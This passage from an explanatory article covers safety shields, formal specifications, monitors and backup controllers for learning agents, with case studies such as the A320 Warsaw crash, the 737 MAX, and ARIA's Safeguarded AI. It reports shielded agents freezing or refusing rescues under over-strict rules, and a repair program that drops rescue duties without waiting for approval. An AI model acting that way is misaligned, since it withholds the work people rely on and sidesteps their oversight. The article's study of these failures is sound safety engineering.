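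After landing, the A320 slows down with the help of thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift. Both are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft should use them only on the ground. The designers had to define "on the ground" by things the aircraft could measure:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}\big(\text{reversers} \rightarrow (\text{left leg} \wedge \text{right leg})\big)\\
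&\mathbf{G}\big(\text{spoilers} \rightarrow ((\text{left leg} \wedge \text{right leg}) \vee (\text{left wheels} \wedge \text{right wheels}))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here "left leg" means that the shock absorber of the left main landing gear is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg. "Left wheels" means that the wheels on that side are turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).

The crew approached faster than usual because they expected a sudden change of wind, and they banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the first condition was false, and so was the second, because the tyres were sliding on the water and not turning fast enough. Once the left leg was down, the spoilers were fully out within two seconds and the reversers reached full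 power within five. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left leg touched down. The aircraft left the runway at about 130 km/h.

The sensors gave correct readings, since the left leg was in the air. The fault was in how the intention had been translated into a rule. A pilot would consider an aircraft rolling on its right wheels and nose wheel to have landed, but under the written condition it was still flying, and the crew could not override the interlock. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, the aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996) reconstructs the landing from the official Polish report. He estimates that the wings were still carrying about 51.5 tonnes just after the first touchdown, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was enough to compress one leg but not two, so even a level landing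 would have delayed the braking by about four seconds.

The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and named the design of the braking systems as a further factor. Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had only 2,830. If the interlock had required only one main leg and the nose leg, as on the larger A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres. If the crew had kept their speed within the airline's limit, it would have stopped after 2,700 metres even with the old interlock. He sees no use in singling out one cause.

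The rule was changed so that the spoilers partly extend when only one main leg is compressed, instead of requiring both. In August 1996, the French aviation authority DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave operators of the A320 and A321 a year to activate this new function. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997), which explains how the function works, proposed the same requirement in the US. Neither document mentions Warsaw, but both requirements were meant to prevent delays in braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways.

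Designers who penalized an automatic pilot for using the reversers in the air would have needed the same definition of "on the ground" and could have made the same mistake. But a penalty is finite, so an automatic pilot about to run off the runway might have accepted it and braked. A hard constraint rules out that trade, so a mistake in translating it can do more harm than the same mistake in a penalty.

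### Checks for weak and empty rules

A system can satisfy a rule simply because the situation the rule covers never arises. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of the rule that a request is always followed by an acknowledgment, which holds in a system that never receives a request. The lawnmower rule would pass vacuously if someone had swapped the height limits in the definition of a child, so that a child had to be both taller than 1.5 metres and shorter than 0.5 metres, because nobody would count as a child.

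Beer and colleagues, at IBM's Haifa research laboratory, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings. Software finds vacuous passes by changing part of the formula and checking again. If $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \text{off})$ still holds after "false" replaces "off", no child ever appears. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies this idea to the quality of the specification itself. Under a shield, some vacuous passes are harmless. For example, a rule about how to brake on the top step never applies if another rule keeps the robot off the stairs.

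Vacuity checks matter because engineers rarely scrutinize a successful proof. When a rule fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule. If engineers find nothing wrong with that run, they know the rule is too strict. When the rule holds, most model checkers report only that it holds, so a rule that is too weak goes unnoticed.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program coordinates several computers that store or process the same data. Over more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none of them in the complicated protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the programs to networks and disks, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. In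 this small sample of research prototypes, mistakes in the surrounding code were more common than mistakes in specifying what the programs should do.

One of the specification bugs was a check that could never fail. A client program read a post, continued only if the post's text was "Uploaded", and then checked that the post was not empty. It should have checked that the post's photo was not empty.

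The other bug was an omission in the specification. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that receives the same "add one" request twice should add one only once. The server did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap. Unlike Fonseca and colleagues, they did not take "linearizability", the standard term for the property they had set out to prove, to include this requirement.

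To find such omissions, the researchers wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require what the disabled piece did. For three functions of this server, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find the gap. Because the tool only disables existing code, it will miss a requirement that programmers left out of both the program and the specification.

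### Showing people examples

Designers can also have software generate short runs and ask people which ones should be allowed. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some readers would have avoided their mistakes if they had been required to give one run that satisfies the formula and one that breaks it. If the mower's designers are unsure which of two formulas to use, a program can find a run that one allows and the other forbids, and show it to the owner, who doesn't need to know any logic. A pilot would probably have objected to a run in which the A320 moves along on its right landing gear with its wheels sliding while the interlock blocks the reversers.

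But someone has to see the right run, and the number of possible runs grows quickly. Two predicates over four seconds allow 256 runs, and ten predicates over ten seconds allow about 10³⁰. Software can narrow the choice by comparing candidate formulas, but it can compare only formulas that somebody has thought of.

### Explaining why a shield cannot exist

Some rules ask for more than any system can do. The synthesis algorithm then reports that no shield exists, and its evidence is a complete winning strategy for the environment, which can be too large to understand. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest sequence of events that defeats every possible shield. In their first example, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step and the system answers with a whole number $y$. The rule is

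$$\mathbf{G}\big[\,(x<2 \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(y>1)) \;\wedge\; (x\ge 2 \rightarrow y<x)\,\big].$$

Each half looks reasonable. But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system must answer the second move with a number that is greater than 1 and less than 2, and no whole number is. The method finds this by writing out the rule $\varphi$ for one step, then two, and so on, and asking a solver each time whether the environment has moves that break it whatever the system does. For two steps the question is

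$$\exists x_0, x_1\;\, \forall y_0, y_1:\;\, \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1),$$

where $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ are the rule's requirements at the first and second steps.

The explanation "1, then 2" is *unconditional*, because the environment can fix its moves in advance. Some impossible rules have only *conditional* explanations, in which the environment has to react to what the system does. Searching for conditional explanations finds one for every impossible safety rule if the search looks far enough ahead, but it is much slower. On a set of industrial examples, the faster version of the method searched 100 steps for unconditional explanations in under 15 seconds, excluding a few seconds of preparation. Conditional searches of ten steps took from about six minutes to an hour and a half.

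Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. An unconditional explanation showed that the wind in the specification was too strong for any manoeuvre to help. A conditional one showed the wind reversing direction between one step and the next, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Engineers can then restrict the wind in the specification until a shield exists. This is the right repair if real wind never behaves in the ways they exclude. If it sometimes does, the shield fails in that weather, and the engineers get no further warning.

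### Consistent, but not what was meant

Suppose two mower owners approve the formula $\mathbf{G}(\text{child} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{off})$. The first wants the mower to resume once the child has gone. The second wants it to stay off until an adult presses the button, and has not noticed that the formula allows it to restart before then. A vacuity check, a proof or a search for contradictions uses only the formula, the model and perhaps the program. These are the same for both owners, so the result must be the same too, even though the formula matches only the first owner's intention. More powerful software would not change this, because it would still have no information about what each owner wants.

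Only information from outside the formula can distinguish the two cases, such as an owner's reaction to a sample run, a list of situations with the correct response to each, or an accident. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who did not write a specification write the tests for it. This works best when the two people make different mistakes. Nine of 11 students misunderstood "until" in the same way, so a tester with similar training might well have approved the formula too.

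## When a correct rule is applied to wrong facts

Even a formula that both mower owners would approve cannot protect a child the mower fails to detect. A program that classifies camera images sets the predicate "child". If the program mistakes a crouching child for a dog, "child" is false and the formula allows the blade to run. Shields have the same weakness. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

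A shield takes two things for granted: the environment model and the *labelling*, which determines which predicates are true in each state. Mathematically, the labelling is a function $L$ that gives every state $s$ the set $L(s)$ of predicates that hold there. A real system never has the state itself. It has a sensor reading $o$, from which it computes an estimate $\hat L(o)$. The shield therefore enforces its formula on the sequence $\hat L(o_0), \hat L(o_1), \hat L(o_2), \dots$, while people care about $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \dots$

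### Two ways to flood a tank

The shield for the water tank assumes that the level rises by at most 2 litres a second. It permits opening the valve when the tank holds up to 93 litres, and the valve then has to stay open for three seconds. Suppose that the sensor in one tank reads 5 litres too low, and that another tank has an accurate sensor but an inflow that can reach 3 litres a second.

| Seconds after the valve opens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
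|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensor: real level | 95 | 97 | 99 | overflowing |
| Low sensor: reading | 90 | 92 | 94 | 95 |
| Fast inflow: real level and reading | 93 | 96 | 99 | overflowing |

The fast inflow adds 9 litres to the 93 already there, which makes 102 in a tank that holds 100. In both tanks, the shield approved opening the valve, and every reading satisfied the rule until the water overflowed. With the low sensor, the readings still satisfy the rule afterwards, because they stay at 95 while water spills out. They also fit the model, which allows a steady level with an open valve. With the fast inflow, the level rises by three litres in the first second, which already contradicts the model.

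People made both mistakes, one when calibrating the sensor and the other when writing down the flow rate, but these are mistakes about facts. An engineer can measure the inflow with a bucket and a stopwatch, whereas no instrument measures whether parents wanted the toys on a shelf. Errors in the model are therefore easier to correct than errors in an objective, provided someone thinks to take the measurement. Replacing the rule with a penalty for overflowing would not help with the sensor that reads low, since the agent would calculate the penalty from the same readings.

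### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic protection acted on a false reading. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was too high. It was meant to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up and to make it feel to pilots like earlier 737s.

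On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The next morning, minutes after taking off from Jakarta, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to Medcom.id, the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the replacement sensor had a bias of 21°, which the installation test failed to reveal. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators traced the error to a company that had refurbished the sensor. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases, according to Fortune (2020), a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

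The aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing had let MCAS act on just one. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) lists this vulnerability among a wider set of faulty assumptions. According to AirInsight's account of the report, Boeing also expected pilots to deal with a malfunction, although most of them did not know MCAS existed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that a Boeing employee questioned the use of a single sensor during development.

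At Warsaw, the Airbus had correct sensor readings but a badly translated rule. On the Lion Air flight, lowering the nose would have been reasonable if the angle of attack had been as high as the sensor indicated. The pilots were the fallback, but the model of the environment included a wrong assumption about how quickly they would react. MCAS therefore had errors in both the sensor data and the environment model that a protection depends on, and the error about the pilots removed the safeguard against the faulty sensor.

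Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the two sensors and act only if they agree, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. It also acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can override it with the control column. The US aviation regulator required the use of two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

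Comparing sensors works well if they fail independently. If each gave a false reading on one flight in 10,000, both would do so on about one flight in 100 million. But if the same workshop miscalibrated both in the same way, they would show the same false angle. When the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off, which prevents it from acting on a false alarm but leaves the aircraft without its protection.

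### Shields for uncertain readings

A predicate such as "angle too high" is either true or false, so it leaves out any uncertainty in the reading before the rule applies. A shield can account for this uncertainty by tracking every state that fits the readings and permitting an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the tank's sensor is accurate to within 2 litres, a reading of 93 litres may mean anything from 91 to 95. Opening the valve is safe only up to 93 litres, so this shield permits it only at readings of 91 or less.

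*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such environments partially observable. Computing the best policy for them is hard and sometimes impossible, but a shield can be cautious and permit only some of the safe actions. Researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples. However, somebody still has to specify the margin of error. A shield built for a sensor error of 2 litres would fail if the sensor read 5 litres low, because a real level of 95 would appear as 90.

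The same article suggests giving sensor failures a probability, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Engineers then have to estimate how often failures occur and whether they occur together. If failures are independent, a camera that misses a child in one image out of a thousand will almost never miss the same child ten times in a row. But if the child is behind a bush, the camera may well miss the child in all ten images.

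### A model can be right without being exact

Engineers who don't know whether the inflow can reach 2 or 3 litres a second can allow for both. The shield then forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, since 90 + 3 × 3 = 99, and prevents overflow in either case. This over-approximation reduces usable capacity by 3 litres. Engineers need to know only a limit that the inflow never exceeds, not the real inflow.

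A limit that is too generous makes a shield impossible. If the engineers allowed for 33 litres a second, three seconds could add 99 litres, and opening the valve would be unsafe at any level above zero. But keeping it closed forever would let the tank run dry. The algorithm would correctly report that no shield exists, and the engineers would have to find a tighter limit or give up. A model therefore has to include everything that can really happen while still leaving the agent a safe action.

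### Learning the model from data

One way to find such limits is to measure them. Suppose the household robot's gripper has carried 100 toys without dropping any. The simplest estimate of its drop rate is zero, and a shield that used this estimate would treat drops as impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a range for each probability. For an outcome that never occurred in $N$ trials, the upper end of the range is

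$$1-\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. With $\tau$ at 5%, the gripper's drop rate could be as high as 3.6% after 100 trials and 0.37% after 1,000. The shield assumes the worst value in every range.

A larger model needs wider ranges, because even one range that misses the true value can invalidate the guarantee. For 95% confidence that all of a thousand ranges are correct, the researchers' method would set $\tau$ at 0.005%. After 100 trials without a drop, the upper end of the range would then be about 10%.

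Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every true probability lies within its range, every policy the shield permits meets the safety limit in the real environment. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the ranges, both during and after training. They also bound how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy, and this loss shrinks as more data narrows the ranges.

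No amount of data can prove that an event never happens. The method therefore assumes either that the possible transitions are known, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and $\tau$ is 5%, then 368 trials without a drop are enough to rule out drops. A gripper that drops one toy in 500 has a 48% chance of passing this test, and the shield would then plan as if it never dropped anything. A person has to choose this minimum too. The method also assumes that states are labelled correctly, so more data about transitions cannot fix a wrong label.

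The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Their shields met the safety limit throughout. Shields that used single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave probability ranges so wide that the researchers could not build a robust shield. With more data, the rewards approached those of a shield that had the true probabilities. Each safety score came from only 15 test runs, repeated for three random seeds, so small breaches could have gone unnoticed. The samples came from a simulator, and in a real application the guarantee would not cover any difference between the simulator and the world.

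### Models for continuous systems

Nobody can sample every state of a machine whose speed and angle vary continuously. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that fits a smooth function to the available data and gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses these margins to decide when a learning agent may act.

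The method needs a backup controller, a simple program that can keep the machine inside some set of states $X_{\text{inv}}$ indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then took over for the rest of $N$ steps. For each step it computes a region $\mathcal{E}_t$ that should contain the real state with very high probability. The agent may act only if

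$$\mathcal{E}_0,\dots,\mathcal{E}_N \subseteq X_{\text{safe}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{E}_N \subseteq X_{\text{inv}}.$$

The check passes only if the machine will stay safe on the way and end up where the backup controller can hold it. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded agents stayed safe in every test. In one obstacle task, the shielded agent earned 22.9 points and never broke the safety constraint. An agent trained with an automatically adjusted penalty earned 34.2 points on the same task but broke the constraint in every run.

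The agents broke constraints early in training, when the Gaussian process had too little data to estimate its uncertainty accurately. The proof holds only if the model's margins are already correct. It also assumes smooth dynamics, known limits on outside disturbances, known sensor noise, and errors close enough to a normal distribution. Someone also has to supply the backup controller and the set of states within which it can keep the system.

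This last requirement matters most in a task with a simulated hopping robot. The robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield gave control to the backup controller at every step because the set of states that Goodall could verify was too small for the learned policy to act.

### Detecting that the model is wrong

Each of these methods relies on assumptions that may fail, so engineers can add a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs. In the tank with the fast inflow, a monitor would raise an alarm after one second, at 96 litres. Closing the valve immediately would prevent a flood, but it would break the rule that each setting must last three seconds. Obeying that rule would let water flow in for two more seconds and flood the tank. In the tank with the low sensor, the monitor would never raise an alarm.

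Some designs combine the monitor with a main controller and a backup controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme she directs, Ammann proposes certifying how all three behave together. Supporters point out that engineers then have to prove only that, for the next few steps, the main controller stays where the backup can take over, as in Goodall's method, rather than prove it safe over a long period.

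Engineers also need a model to prove that a backup controller works. If a car's main and backup controllers both assume a dry road, the backup may be unable to stop the car in time once ice is detected, because it also underestimates the braking distance. A backup controller helps most when it is safe under weaker assumptions than the main one. A drone's backup might be to land, which depends on fewer facts than completing a delivery.

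Learned models may also lack the information a monitor needs. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) notes that today's learned models are good at predicting what comes next but usually don't include operating limits or bounds on uncertainty. A car's model may encode that collisions are more common in fog, but not how the car's own safety changes as visibility falls. A monitor can detect that the car has left the conditions its engineers tested only if someone has written those conditions down.

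### The dispute over open-ended settings

All of these examples have a limited number of relevant facts. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want verified models of much larger systems, and critics doubt that anyone can build them. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that some of the biological proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and that about 40% of the RNA is unknown.

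Supporters reply that safety requires a bound on possible outcomes, not a forecast. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and find no pair that lets the virus in. Nobody would have to predict how often a patient will cough. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a cautious tank shield rejects some harmless valve openings.

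This is a good answer to Dickson's point about starting conditions but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, because the test is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the chemistry of each pair is right. If a protein is missing from the list, the model rules out an infection that can happen. Supporters also cite a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation, where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot later beat some human players, which shows that a rough model can be useful. But the model of the rubber had no proven limit on its error, so the example does not show that a rough model can be sound.

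Critics have also asked to see even a sketch of a sound model of human psychology. A model in which any message might persuade anyone of anything would be sound, but no message would be safe to send under it, the same problem as in the example of the tank with an inflow of 33 litres a second. A tighter model would have to rule out certain reactions, and nobody knows enough to say that no person will ever have them.

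In her reply, Nora Ammann concedes much of this. She proposes separate models for particular contexts, with monitors and backup controllers in case a model fails. Her candidates include power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where the relevant science is fairly solid. She does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on individual people's choices. The remaining dispute is about how much valuable work falls within the suitable domains and whether AI can help people model them fast enough to matter.

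The proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong. Critics also say that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, which is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed" but not to the method.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The critics have asked for demonstrations, which Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to provide. Its original thesis, in early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". By April 2025, nine teams were working on safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first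 AI* (2025).

The programme changed course later that year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. It no longer seemed worthwhile to develop special AI systems to use the programme's tools, because ordinary ones would soon be able to use them. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to the tools, which help people and AI agents write models and check proofs.

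ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove the security of everyday software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann's thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

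Critics and supporters also disagree least about software. People designed the chips and languages that a program runs on, so a model of its surroundings can be much more complete than a model of a cell. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, but the change still delays the test that would do most to settle the dispute.

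Some work on physical applications continues. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, and is now developing and testing tools with companies. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theoretical research on languages that could "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems. Several of these projects have closed and others are still running. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

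She expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, with small, trusted programs to check them. Trust would then rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people would still have to audit. For the tank, an AI system could compute the shield and prove it correct in moments, but an engineer would still have to measure the inflow.

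## Rules that conflict, forbid too much or leave no safe action

Designers who are unsure of a flow rate or a boundary can choose the stricter value, and usually the only harm is that the agent earns less reward. But rules can become so strict that no system can obey them, or that an agent can obey them only by doing nothing. An agent can also reach a state where every action breaks a rule, and then its behaviour depends on what someone decided in advance.

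### Rules that no shield can enforce

Suppose the owners of the hot-water tank replace the limits of 0 and 100 litres with 46 and 54 to keep the level steadier. A shield still exists, but it lets the valve open only at 47 litres, because three seconds open can add six litres, and close only at 50 or above, because three seconds closed can remove three.

If the owners tighten the limits to 47 and 53, the lowest permitted level is 48. When the valve is closed at that level, keeping it closed may let the water fall to 47, and opening it may raise the water to 54. Either action could break the rule, so the state is lost. The algorithm works backwards from that state and marks every other state as lost too, so the winning region is empty.

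The new limits and the rule that each valve setting must last three seconds are both reasonable, but no controller can obey both at these flow rates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises lowering the safety requirements if possible. The owners therefore have to choose between a less steady level and a valve that wears out sooner. This failure does little harm, because the algorithm reports it before anyone fills the tank.

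### Rules that stop the agent from doing its job

Even when a shield exists, it can prevent the agent from doing its job. The algorithm doesn't detect this problem because the safety specification doesn't include the job.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, show how quickly this can happen. In their version of Pac-Man, the player has to eat 97 food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. "Power pellets" scare the ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers forbade eating ghosts. A program called a normative supervisor removed every move that might break this rule, and the trained agent chose among the rest. They then tried two stricter versions of the rule and played 1,000 games with each.

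| Rules | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 0.04 |
| Also keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 0.00 |
| Also keep out of the areas around them | 0% | 0.00 |

With the strictest rules, the agent could not win because some of the food was in the forbidden areas. It could have won under a rule against only the power pellets, but it had learned to play without that rule. When the supervisor removed a forbidden move that the agent's policy favoured, the next best option was sometimes to stand still. The agent then stayed where it was until something in the maze changed, and in some games a ghost ate it first. The two strictest versions would still rate as the best if judged only by the number of ghosts eaten.

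*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated search-and-rescue task. One agent follows a rule to prefer states outside hazard zones. This keeps the robot out of danger, but it also makes the robot refuse to rescue people from those zones whenever it has a preferable alternative.

### Liveness

These rules don't require that something good eventually happens. Such a requirement is called a *liveness* property, and shields cannot in general enforce one. They can only block actions that make success impossible, and waiting one more second rarely does. A drone on its charging pad can wait now and still arrive later, and the same is true a second later, so it may wait forever without taking a forbidden action.

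A deadline keeps the drone from waiting indefinitely. If the flight takes at most 12 minutes and the drone must arrive within 30, the shield can let it wait for 18 minutes and then forbid further waiting. But the designers have to choose the deadline, and the shield needs a model of the whole delivery as well as its dangers. If the deadline were ten minutes, no shield could guarantee that the drone arrives on time, because the flight can take 12.

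*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions another solution, which relies on the random actions that many learning agents occasionally take. If the shield always keeps the destination within reach, such an agent will get there eventually, but it can take a very long time. Suppose an agent acts at random 10% of the time, has four actions, and needs five particular moves in a row that its policy never favours. The probability of making them by chance is $(0.1 \times 0.25)^5$, or about one in 100 million.

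### Outside the winning region

An agent may leave the winning region because of a gust of wind that the model excluded, or start outside it because someone switched on the shield too late. The fallback then takes over, which can be a fixed action or, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests, the safest available action.

Stopping, the obvious fixed action, is safe only if the agent can safely stay where it stops. A car that brakes on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. In Pac-Man, a player standing still between two scared ghosts may break the rule because a ghost can walk into the player. Designers who choose "stop" therefore assume that the agent can safely stay wherever it will need to stop.

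Choosing the safest action also relies on assumptions. A program can calculate which action has the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state, but if the agent left the winning region because the model was wrong, the same model may give the wrong probabilities. The calculation also treats all unsafe states alike. Suppose no action guarantees that a car will avoid a collision. Swerving left gives a 90% chance of hitting a rubbish bin, and swerving right gives an 80% chance of hitting a cyclist. If both count as "collision", the safest action is to swerve towards the cyclist. To prevent this, the designers have to state how bad each outcome is, which is the kind of judgement they needed for the objective.

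### Repairing the rules while the agent runs

A fixed fallback gives up on the original rules. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, instead have a program revise the rules and compute a new shield. Their specifications have the form $\mathcal{A} \rightarrow \mathcal{G}$: if the environment satisfies the assumptions $\mathcal{A}$, the system must satisfy the guarantees $\mathcal{G}$. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane:

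$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{guarantee 1:}\quad &\mathbf{G}(\text{high water} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{pump})\\
\text{guarantee 2:}\quad &\mathbf{G}(\text{methane} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{pump})\\
\text{assumption:}\quad &\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{high water} \wedge \text{methane})
\end{aligned}
$$

The assumption that high water and methane never occur together is what makes the guarantees compatible. A monitor compares every observation with it. If both occur at once, the monitor pauses the agent and passes the record of events to a repair program, which weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. Here it deletes the assumption. A synthesis tool then checks whether a shield still exists. It does not, because one guarantee now requires the pump to run and the other forbids it. The tool produces a strategy with which the environment can force a violation, and the repair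 program uses this strategy to find weaker guarantees. It may need several attempts. For the mine, it changes guarantee 1 to

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{high water} \wedge \neg\text{methane}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}\big),$$

so the pump has to run only when there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions fit the recorded events and that a shield exists for the new specification. The new assumptions and guarantees allow everything the old ones did. The agent's current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent always has a permitted action. But the theorem does not determine which guarantee to weaken. A repair that let the pump run in methane whenever the water was high would also satisfy it. The researchers weaken guarantee 1 because they assume that pumping in methane is the greater danger, a ranking that is not in the original formulas.

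The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held and were tested in one where it sometimes failed. Their reward depended on energy prices, the cost of switching the pump and how long the water stayed high.

| Controller | Test runs that obeyed the revised rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program from the original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed program from the revised rules | 100% | −1,018 |
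| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with an automatically adjusted penalty | 1% | −691 |
| Learning agent with the repairing shield | 100% | −765 |

The repairing shield was the only method that complied fully and still earned a reward close to that of the other learning agents. But the revised rules allow the water to stay high for as long as there is methane, so a run could count as a success even if the mine flooded. The researchers also tried requiring that high water always eventually recede, but this meant assuming that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps in a row. No finite record can disprove that assumption, so the monitor can only warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time.

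A second test used the arcade game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers at four depths and must never run out of oxygen. Under the original assumptions, oxygen fell by one unit per step. In the test, it fell by two per step once it reached 48 units. The specification treats this faster rate as permanent, so a full supply of 64 units lasts 32 steps. A round trip to the second depth takes 22 steps, but trips to the third and fourth take 34 and 46. The repair program kept the oxygen rule and deleted the duty to rescue divers at the two deepest levels.

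With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every test run. With the repairing shield, it never ran out and earned an average of 59 points. Agents trained with caps on expected cost also never ran out, but they earned only about 20. The researchers counted a run as a success if the oxygen lasted, even if the submarine rescued no one. The program prints a record of each repair, so a person can see that it has dropped the goal of rescuing the deepest divers and can object, but it does not wait for approval. The agent must also pause during the repair, which Georgescu and colleagues say can be slow for large specifications. Many machines cannot pause safely.

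### Duties that conflict

The mine's two guarantees fit a definition in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). If $\mathcal{T}^{\phi}(s)$ is the set of actions that fulfil duty $\phi$ in state $s$, two duties conflict when

$$\mathcal{T}^{\phi}(s) \cap \mathcal{T}^{\phi'}(s) = \varnothing,$$

which means that no action fulfils both. In the paper's example, an agent with a duty to rescue people is on a bridge, and moving forward might push someone else into the water. It needs an order of priority between the duties.

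Neufeld and colleagues write such priorities in *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of duties and permissions in which a rule usually holds but a stronger rule can override it. For a delivery drone, two rules might be

$$
\begin{aligned}
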